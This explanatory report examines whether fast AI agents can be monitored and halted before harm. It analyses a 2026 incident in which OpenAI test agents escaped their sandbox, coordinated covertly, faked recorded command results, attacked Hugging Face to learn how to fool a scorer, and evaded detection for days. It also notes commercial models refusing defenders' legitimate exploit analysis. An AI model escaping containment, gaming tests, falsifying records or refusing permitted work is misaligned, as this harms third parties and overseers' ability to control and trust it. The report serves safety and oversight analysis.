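# Can fast-moving AI systems be monitored and corrected before they do harm?

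## What does it mean to correct an AI system in time?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, browsing the web or sending messages, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions and leaves its user to act. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent observes the current state, forms a plan, calls a tool, records the result and starts again. A person may check every pass through the loop or none. The agents that cause the most concern run on frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones.

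Correcting a fast-moving AI system in time means noticing that it is doing something harmful, or is about to, and stopping it before the damage becomes permanent. This is already a practical problem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Developers try to prevent harm in advance with evaluations and sandboxes, but they still need to monitor agents. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, often before release and with some safeguards switched off. They are not enough because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions beforehand (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching outside systems. Raftari points out that a network route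 carries no information about permission. If a path to a real company's server exists, the sandbox cannot distinguish a practice attack from a real one. An agent can also intrude on outside systems without a hostile aim. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training or testing by a method the designers did not intend, is enough if that method involves somebody else's computers.

### Before, during and after an action

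People check an agent using its transcript, the full record of one run, including what the agent saw, its written reasoning and its actions. The reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers use monitors. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's transcript or actions and flags anything suspicious.

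A check before an action blocks the action until the check passes. A blocking monitor does this automatically. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action before the agent can take it. In a check during the run, a person watches the agent work and interrupts it when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, were more likely to approve each action in advance, while experienced users more often let the agent work and interrupted when something went wrong.

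An after-the-fact monitor reviews what an agent has done, minutes to months later. Laboratories call this offline monitoring. OpenAI uses such a monitor on its internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the company built it on its model GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it reads the agents' tool use and reasoning after a session ends and passes suspicious cases to people.

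"Before" and "after" here refer to a single action. A run contains many actions, so reviewing one after it happens can still prevent a later one. For example, a flag on the third action can come in time to prevent the fortieth. A review that begins only after the session ends loses most of that advantage, though it can still prevent harm in later sessions, or harm that unfolds more slowly than the session did.

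Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how an agent is set up, and that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different setups. They sorted 695 documented incidents by what went wrong between the system and the people around it. A journalist to whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot was declaring its love in 2023 could close the window. When Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database in 2025, the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. The sample comes from a public repository, which holds only incidents that somebody noticed, and this limits what it can show about whether people can correct AI systems in time.

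### From the first sign to the halt

Suppose an agent starts copying files that have nothing to do with its task. A monitor has to flag the copying, and a person has to notice the flag, perhaps in a queue with many others. Someone with the authority to interrupt the work has to decide that the copying is serious enough to do so. Then the system has to stop, which may mean ending one process, or finding the passwords the agent has copied and every other run that is using them.

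*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause civilizational catastrophe, describes a similar sequence of steps (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and adds that they can overlap. For example, an automatic limit can shut a system down at a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. Some safeguards work without detection. An agent that doesn't have the password to a database can't delete it, even if nobody is monitoring the agent.

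For everything that does depend on detection, two durations decide the outcome. Time to stop runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until the system halts, through all the steps above. Time to harm runs from the same first sign to damage that nobody can undo. Correction succeeds when

time to stop < time to harm.

Security engineers have worked with this condition for decades. The security writer Winn Schwartau states it as P > D + R, meaning that a protection must hold for longer than detection and reaction take together. In one of his examples, software detects an intruder on a company network in ten seconds. Notifying the person on duty takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five more, and the repair takes another two. Detection accounts for less than 2 percent of the total of nine minutes and ten seconds, so a detector twice as fast would save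 only five seconds.

In practice monitors miss things and response times vary, so the condition also needs a form with probabilities:

chance of prevention = chance of detection × chance that the stop then comes in time.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, used this formula at Sandia Laboratories to estimate whether guards at a nuclear facility would interrupt a thief or saboteur. They split the first factor into the chance that a sensor detects the intruder and the chance that the message reaches the guards. For an AI monitor, the chance of detection is its recall, the share of harmful actions that it flags. Someone must then read the flag, or software must act on it, just as the message must reach the guards.

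### A worked example

In an invented example, a monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions, and halting the agent takes one hour from the first sign. Of three possible kinds of harm, one becomes permanent after ten seconds, one after six hours and one after three days.

| Time to harm | Chance that the stop comes in time | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 0% | 0.9 × 0 = 0% |
| Six hours | 100% | 0.9 × 1 = 90% |
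| Three days | 100% | 0.9 × 1 = 90% |

In the first row a better monitor is worth nothing. Recall could rise to 100 percent and the product would still be zero. Cutting the response from an hour to a minute would not help either. What does help is to check before the action. A blocking monitor with the same 90 percent recall prevents 90 percent of the ten-second harms, because the agent waits for the verdict and the ten seconds do not begin until the monitor lets the action through. (An automatic cut-off that worked within ten seconds would also meet the condition. But when the harm is a single command, such as a deletion, there may be no interval for it to work in.)

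The drawback is that harmless actions have to wait too, and the monitor will flag some of them by mistake, which is called a false alarm. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a hundred, it interrupts legitimate work a hundred times a day.

The other two rows look equally safe only because the example assumes that the response always takes exactly an hour. If one alarm in four arrives at night and waits ten hours for a response, the chance of preventing the six-hour harm falls to 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68 percent, while the chance of preventing the three-day harm stays at 90 percent.

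The table assumes that every flag comes at the first sign, but flags can come too late to act on. Bennett and Sasser work through the case of a saboteur who climbs a fence, crosses open ground and forces two locked doors, while the guards need about four minutes to arrive. A camera outside has a 30 percent chance of spotting the intruder with more than seven minutes left. A sensor at the first door has a 97 percent chance with 3.6 minutes left. The sensor at the second door is just as reliable, but by then only six seconds are left. Together, the sensors detect more than 99.9 percent of saboteurs, but the chance of interruption is only 35 percent because the reliable sensors are too far along the path. Raising the camera's detection rate to 80 percent increases the chance of interruption to 75 percent. Halving the guards' response time instead increases it to 91 percent, because an alarm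 at the first door then leaves them time to act.

A recall figure for an AI monitor can be misleading in the same way. If researchers measured it on finished transcripts, it includes flags that the monitor could raise only near the end of the run, with the equivalent of six seconds left.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

Time to harm ends when nobody can undo the damage, so the deadline for correction depends on what people can repair. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, the deadline is the deletion itself. If there is a backup, the deadline is when the backup expires, or when others have acted because the data was missing.

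*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sorts effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible ones. A bank transfer still within its cancellation window is pausable, and a wrong charge that the seller refunds is compensable. The paper also judges an undo by its consequences. Restoring a file on one's own machine does not retract a version that is already public, and cancelling an agent's action does not delete the data it has copied. Outages are only partly reversible, because engineers can restart a service but cannot give customers back the time they lost. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, while fixing a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

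It is easy to misjudge which actions can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated the reversibility of 536 agent tools on a five-level scale. Of the 481 tools that came with their own labels, 118 had labels that disagreed with the draft ratings. In experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on whether somebody had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. The ratings were useful for deciding when to ask for approval. On recorded runs, a guard that used them held up the relevant action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a specific action. A cruder rule that separated only reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, though 29 attacks is a small sample.

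Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents running on its models and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. An AI model judged each action in isolation, so the figure would not include a series of individually harmless steps that together do something permanent.

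*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work when an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible. Stopping the agent prevents further damage but doesn't repair the damage already done. This leads to the rule in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. If fewer than one action in a hundred is irreversible, the rule need not slow an agent much, provided someone can identify those actions.

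### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry that people may be too slow to correct machines predates AI agents. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) describes it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats Wiener's article as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but a machine may finish its task long before anybody understands how it did so. Criticism then comes too late to matter, so the slowness of human action may nullify human control.

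Wiener argues that an off switch does not solve this, because control also requires information. He compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. When a machine takes in data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." This can happen even without great speed. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had months to prevent the harm but needed even longer to recognize that production should stop.

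Part of Wiener's evidence was an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after ten to twenty hours of play. Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, it puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the good that computers had done.

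The record supported Samuel on the computers of those years. But his passage about the genie rebuts the claim that machines have a will, and the timing argument does not need that claim. The bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner put into it, yet it still bankrupts the owner. Samuel's point also fits present agents less well than it fitted a checkers program because, as Raftari notes, an agent with many tools can find ways of working that its designers did not anticipate. His view does have force before the machine starts, when people can still examine what they are putting in. Wiener drew much the same practical conclusion, that if a machine is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, people had better be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want.

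### Two speeds

Most of Wiener's article concerns a machine that acts faster than its operator, but the closing section, on time scales, discusses the individual scientist. Science develops over such a long time that one person sees only a small part of the process. Wiener held that difficulties arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

AI has both relationships, though the mismatch in the second now runs the other way. The first is between how quickly a running agent acts and the minutes or hours people need to notice and stop it. The second is between the speed of development, or how soon a new model follows the last, and the weeks or months that testers need to find a flaw and developers need to repair it. The time condition applies to both, but the events that start and end the interval differ. For development, the first sign is the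 first evidence of a flaw, the stop is when a repair reaches the models in use, and the harm is whatever the flaw does in the meantime.

A remedy for fast model releases may do little about fast agent actions, and vice versa. An agent could still do permanent damage in ten seconds if developers released models more slowly, and a monitor that blocks harmful actions doesn't give testers more weeks before the next release. But fast releases do affect the monitors, because a monitor that developers have tuned to one model's behavior soon has to check the transcripts of its successor.

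## How fast do AI agents act compared with the people watching them?

In the two weeks after the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's engineers reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents had taken. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is 107 hours and 46 minutes, so the agents took one action about every 22 seconds on average.

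The count of 17,600 actions covers the whole campaign, including the time before the agents reached Hugging Face. Dividing it by the roughly two and a half days they spent inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure gives one action every 12 seconds, which overstates the average rate. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later corrected its wording to distinguish the two durations. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show that one action every 12 seconds is roughly right only for the busiest day.

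The last column below gives the number of people who would have to work at the same time, without a break, to read every action if each action took one minute.

| Period | Recovered actions | Average gap | Readers needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign, 9–13 July | 17,613 | 22 seconds | 2.7 |
| 11–13 July, mostly inside Hugging Face | 12,699 | 18 seconds | 3.4 |
| 11 July alone | 7,677 | 11 seconds | 5.3 |

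Three people reading at all hours could keep up on average, which would take only nine people a day in eight-hour shifts. But they would fall behind on 11 July. If the actions came evenly through each day, the three readers would end that day with about 3,400 actions unread, and would still have about 1,500 unread when the attack ended on 13 July. A single reader who never slept would finish almost eight days after the attack ended.

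A minute per action is a guess. It is too short for some actions, because the agents compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that the engineers found after reproducing the agents' encryption key. A minute may be too long for the other actions if a person can review them in groups. The engineers sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters, and at a minute per cluster, one person reading nonstop could just keep pace. But they did the sorting afterwards, when they already knew which actions belonged to the attack.

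The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes somebody has already separated the attack from everything else, which nobody had done during the attack.

### The number of agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack from inside OpenAI. The company's tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, about one every six seconds. Each agent's transcript was also very long. The 17,600 actions Hugging Face could recover are therefore only part of the agents' work, and the 22-second average is for the whole group, not for any single agent.

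OpenAI ran an even larger group on purpose in September. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid motion. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached its result about 88 hours after the first agents started. In that time it sent 2.7 million messages, or about 8.5 a second. If each message took a minute to read, keeping up would require more than 500 people reading at once, or about 1,500 people a day in shifts.

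Messages were a small part of the agents' output, which totaled about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, which is fast for mathematics, each agent wrote on average a little over seven times as fast as a person can read. Keeping up with the whole group would take about 74,000 people reading at once.

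Most of the gap comes from the number of agents. A team of eight could in principle follow one such agent, and a developer might accept that level of staffing for a dangerous experiment. No developer could do the same for 10,000 agents. A slower model would not help much, because OpenAI would still have needed 10,000 readers even if each agent had written at human reading speed.

Adding agents does not necessarily make any one chain of actions finish sooner. In the mathematics run, more agents would not have made each step of an argument faster to write. But agents can save one another time by sharing what they find. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the Hugging Face attack that one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them where the other agents could get them.

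### How long agents work alone

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do by itself is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour time horizon therefore does not necessarily run for two hours.

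To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. That figure is an average, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

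METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press coverage summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which works out to about a tenfold increase in a year.

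The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, which are based on few attempts for some tasks and on estimates for others. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in human times were as large as the differences between people. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

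The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete also represents more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. It found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and half-hour tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

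According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people in clock time on the tasks the agents complete, though the difference varies widely between setups. An agent five times as fast would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight hours, without needing to ask its supervisor for help. The supervisor would then have a week's worth of work to check at the end of a single day.

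The actual runs were longer than that. The mathematics agents worked for 88 hours, though people stepped in to combine the most useful findings of different groups and feed them back as new prompts. The Hugging Face campaign lasted four and a half days, and no person approved its steps.

Models are still weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. METR also asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness does little to reduce the security risk, because an agent breaking into a computer can check most of its own progress, for example by trying a stolen password to see if it opens the account.

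### The speed of an attack

For defenders, an attacker's rate of actions matters less than how soon it gains enough access to do harm. On 11 July the agents went from a first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to root access, meaning full control of a machine, in 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). They had root access by 19:53 UTC, and at 22:43 they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the whole progression from running code on one worker process to administrator-level control in several clusters took under 13 hours.

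The agents took about 1,560 actions between the foothold and root access, assuming they worked at that day's average rate. A person reading one action a minute would have read 293 of them in that time.

After a software flaw is disclosed, defenders have to install a repair before attackers can exploit it. For several of the flaws in this case they had no time to do so, because the agents found zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported and for which no repair existed. OpenAI had closed one hole in its internal software server on 5 and 6 July and restarted its tests on the 7th. By the night of the 9th an agent had reached the internet through a different hole in the same server.

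This was one unusual test, with many of OpenAI's normal safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how fast AI-assisted attacks typically are. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a wider view of such attacks in November 2026 and found them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

Persistence may matter as much as speed. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. In the part of their analysis that Fortune (2026) quotes, Hugging Face's engineers point to how many paths an agent can try and how quickly it replaces the ones that fail. A human intruder who fails a few thousand times will probably give up, or at least stop for the night. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and OpenAI found that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox.

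### Why the fastest actor does not always win

All those failures took time, and that time was available to the defenders. More than a day and a half passed between the first recovered action and the entry into Hugging Face's production systems. After that the agents needed nearly five hours to take full control of a machine. Set against the condition that the time to stop must be shorter than the time to harm, these are long intervals. A team that could halt the agents within an hour of the first alarm would have had time to do it, even if the alarm came only with the first foothold. A team that took ten hours to respond overnight would have been too late to prevent the root access. (11 July was a Saturday.)

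The attack took so many steps because the agents had to look for a way around each barrier. Dubach recounts that Hugging Face's access controls blocked 84 operations aimed at its stores of credentials and keys. The controls did this without a person having to keep up with the agents.

Administrator rights would have let the agents at Hugging Face do permanent damage with a single command, but they did not go that far. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, the agent used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents chose that setting without any intervention by the defenders. The useful time for people to act was in the hours before the agents gained administrator rights.

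Agents also have to wait for other computers. The program they planted on Hugging Face's machines checked for new instructions every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results, so an exchange with one machine could take several seconds however fast the model wrote. But the agents ran code on 41 of these worker processes, and one could respond while another was waiting. Slow outside systems delay work in which each step depends on the last, but they do much less to limit a search that can run thousands of attempts at once, and the attack was partly such a search.

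Defenders have fast AI too, and Hugging Face used it both to detect the attack and to investigate it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses language models to separate real warning signs from daily noise, and the link between several such signs revealed the attack. Afterwards, the company ran AI agents over the full log of the attackers' actions to rebuild the timeline, because doing so by hand was not practical. The 294 hours of reading calculated above is therefore an obstacle only for human reviewers.

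Using AI for defense caused its own delays. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused to analyze an exploit, treating the request as if it were an attempt to launch one. The engineers had to set up an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines before they could decode the agents' traffic. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI read some 1,300 transcripts, and they describe the agents they used as often unreliable. People still have to check the conclusions of an AI that reads quickly but makes mistakes.

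Even with AI detection, Hugging Face did not cut off the agents' access until 13 July, two days after they had entered its production systems.

The defenders' main advantage is that they can start earlier. OpenAI recommends that organizations have their own agents attack their systems continuously, to find new gaps before anyone else does. At least one of the gaps at Hugging Face was ordinary. The credential that opened several clusters at 22:43 belonged to an account that had been given full administrator rights by mistake during setup. Defenders could have looked for that error at any time before July, with or without agents.

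## Why were OpenAI's agents not stopped before they broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI had its first chance to intervene more than six weeks before the break-in. From 12 May 2026, agents in its training runs left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some of them had also used this server to reach the internet, which their tasks did not allow. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents going online without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, released on 26 August.

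A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also found that the agents taking the test were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

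The technical report does not explain this advice. Perhaps the link to ExploitGym was reassuring. Agents in a hacking test will naturally behave like hackers, so a scan of the network may have looked like part of the exercise. But the agents had gained administrator rights over the server the evening before. Staff found evidence of this only on 5 July, almost nine days after the agents gained those rights, when the agents' heavy use had crashed the server.

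OpenAI reacted more firmly this time. It took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the security hole it had found and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It also reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The rebuild repaired the server and, as a side effect, erased the message board, but it did not change what the models had already learned. The unreleased research model that later drove the attack had been in training during the weeks when the message board and the forbidden internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the proper tools did not work, and that some of them earned a reward for it.

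The leaders who handled the 5 July incident were also unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But one team at the company had seen the board in late May, and the on-call staff had found it on 27 June. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating for weeks, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would do it again on the new server.

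### From the restart to the break-in

At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents used it to reach an outside website. The agent that got online on the night of 9 July was therefore not the first. A new message board appeared on the afternoon of 8 July. On 10 July agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and at 04:38 on 11 July they obtained internal data from one of the company's production servers for the first time. Eleven and a half hours later, an agent ran its own commands there.

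The agents were trying to pass their test. Some of its 898 tasks may have no solution. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier and passed.

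OpenAI did not stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. The remaining agents kept collecting credentials and private code until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

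According to a finding Schneier quotes, the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about new activity inside OpenAI finally exposed the agents at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that this reply made OpenAI realize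 both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert came almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and OpenAI made the connection only with Hugging Face's help.

### Which step failed?

The timestamps in OpenAI's technical report give the following intervals.

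| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about network scanning, 27 June | First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | 2 weeks |
| First internet access after the rebuild, 8 July, 00:06 | First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4½ hours |
| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7½ hours |
| OpenAI's next alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins to stop the runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5½ hours |

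OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a little over three days after they gained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI took almost twelve days from that access to stop them. It responded quickly once it took an alert seriously, but about 98 percent of those twelve days had passed before that alert, on 19 July. If OpenAI had reacted as quickly to the internet access, it would have begun stopping the runs 71 hours before the break-in.

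In late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, people at OpenAI saw agents going beyond their tasks but misinterpreted what they saw. They treated the message board as a detail of a hacking test, or the compromise as a hole in a piece of software, and did not conclude that agents from separate runs were working together to get out. No group seems to have had all three observations. Detection failed only later, between 8 and 11 July, a period for which the technical report mentions no alert at OpenAI.

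OpenAI concluded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but wrote in a blog post the same day that they "should have."

There is less evidence about whether staff had the authority to stop the evaluation. OpenAI does not report that anybody tried to stop it and lacked the power to do so. It now promises clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that these matters were unclear before. Somebody approved the restart on 7 July, two days after staff discovered that agents controlled the server.

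Pausing ExploitGym for a few days on any of these dates would only have lost OpenAI some computing time and delayed the result, because no customer depended on this internal test. Pausing a test like this is a much easier decision than shutting down a service that people are using, which makes the advice of 27 June harder to defend.

Human response time did matter on 19 July, when the agents were attacking OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. According to the technical report, they did this at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the tool had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine. Staff began stopping the runs more than an hour and a half later, about five and a half hours after the alert.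 That response time would have been ample to protect Hugging Face on 8 July, but on the 19th the agents read OpenAI's secrets in about half that time.

Those five and a half hours also cover only the start of the shutdown. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and said it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July. On 29 July it found one more version of the model still running. Ending one test therefore took hours, while taking the model out of use took ten days.

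### Would monitoring have caught the agents?

Before the attack, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of the work of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI writes in its blog post that if the monitoring system it had deployed by August had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

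The agents' own words support the claim. They made little effort to hide their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found that when they planned to tamper with their records, their stated aim was always to deceive the automated scorer, never people. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token," and noted that this was arguably unauthorized. Others refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. One held back over similar doubts, but when another agent posted a "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, it took the post as authorization. A fairly simple monitor could have flagged such passages, and a day's warning is more than four times as long as OpenAI needed to start stopping the runs on 19 July.

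But this is a judgment in hindsight. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall on the types of behavior that occurred in the incident. Success on the same incident shows that the monitor can recognize this attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor would recognize a different one. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

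The company also gives no figure for false alarms. In a hacking test, nearly every transcript contains something that would be alarming elsewhere. A monitor that flagged all of it would have paged the security team every day, including before the break-in.

"More than a day" is also a loose standard, because the agents had been online for over three days before they got into Hugging Face. A page exactly one day before the break-in would have come 52 hours after they first reached the internet, so OpenAI's claim would hold even if the monitor had missed everything the agents did in the first two days. Staff would also have had to act on the page. On 27 June they received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation, found the message board and let the run continue. The claim therefore depends on people reacting differently next time, which OpenAI's new rules for urgent alerts are meant to ensure.

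Monitors may also have been reading falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined, in which agents had faked the recorded result of a command. These were small and obvious experiments, and the investigators cannot rule out that they missed subtler ones. OpenAI, however, states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the investigators got their transcripts from OpenAI. The agents' reasoning remained readable throughout, so faked results weaken monitoring of actions more than monitoring of reasoning.

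OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, which reviews an agent's riskier actions and can block them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tried. In another experiment, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software setup that its customers' agents work with, and the models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. These results are somewhat better evidence than those for the chain-of-thought monitor, because OpenAI reports adjusting only that monitor to the incident, but the company chose the test cases itself.

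OpenAI had left such protections out to measure the most its models could do. A safeguard that blocks hacking would spoil a hacking test, but OpenAI could have run a monitor that reads the transcripts and calls a person when an agent leaves the test environment, without changing the agents' scores.

### Ordinary security failings

Many security experts think the case needs no explanation specific to AI. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls it a major operational failure. The agents were isolated from one another, but all could reach a shared component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually break out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau thinks OpenAI did not work from that assumption, even though it was testing models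 it had trained to find security flaws. The security veteran Jake Williams also calls it a control failure, because a model that could do these things "was not fully contained in a sandbox" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

Critics also fault Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar, who sees "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense." The agents used old techniques and made so much noise that a careful human intruder would have been harder to catch. Hugging Face's software detected the attack but did not page anyone in time. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln calls this "the exact gap between seeing and stopping." Hugging Face has since changed its alerts and says a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day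 of the week.

So two companies with different systems failed at a similar point. Both had software that detected the danger, but this did not lead either company to decide in time to intervene.

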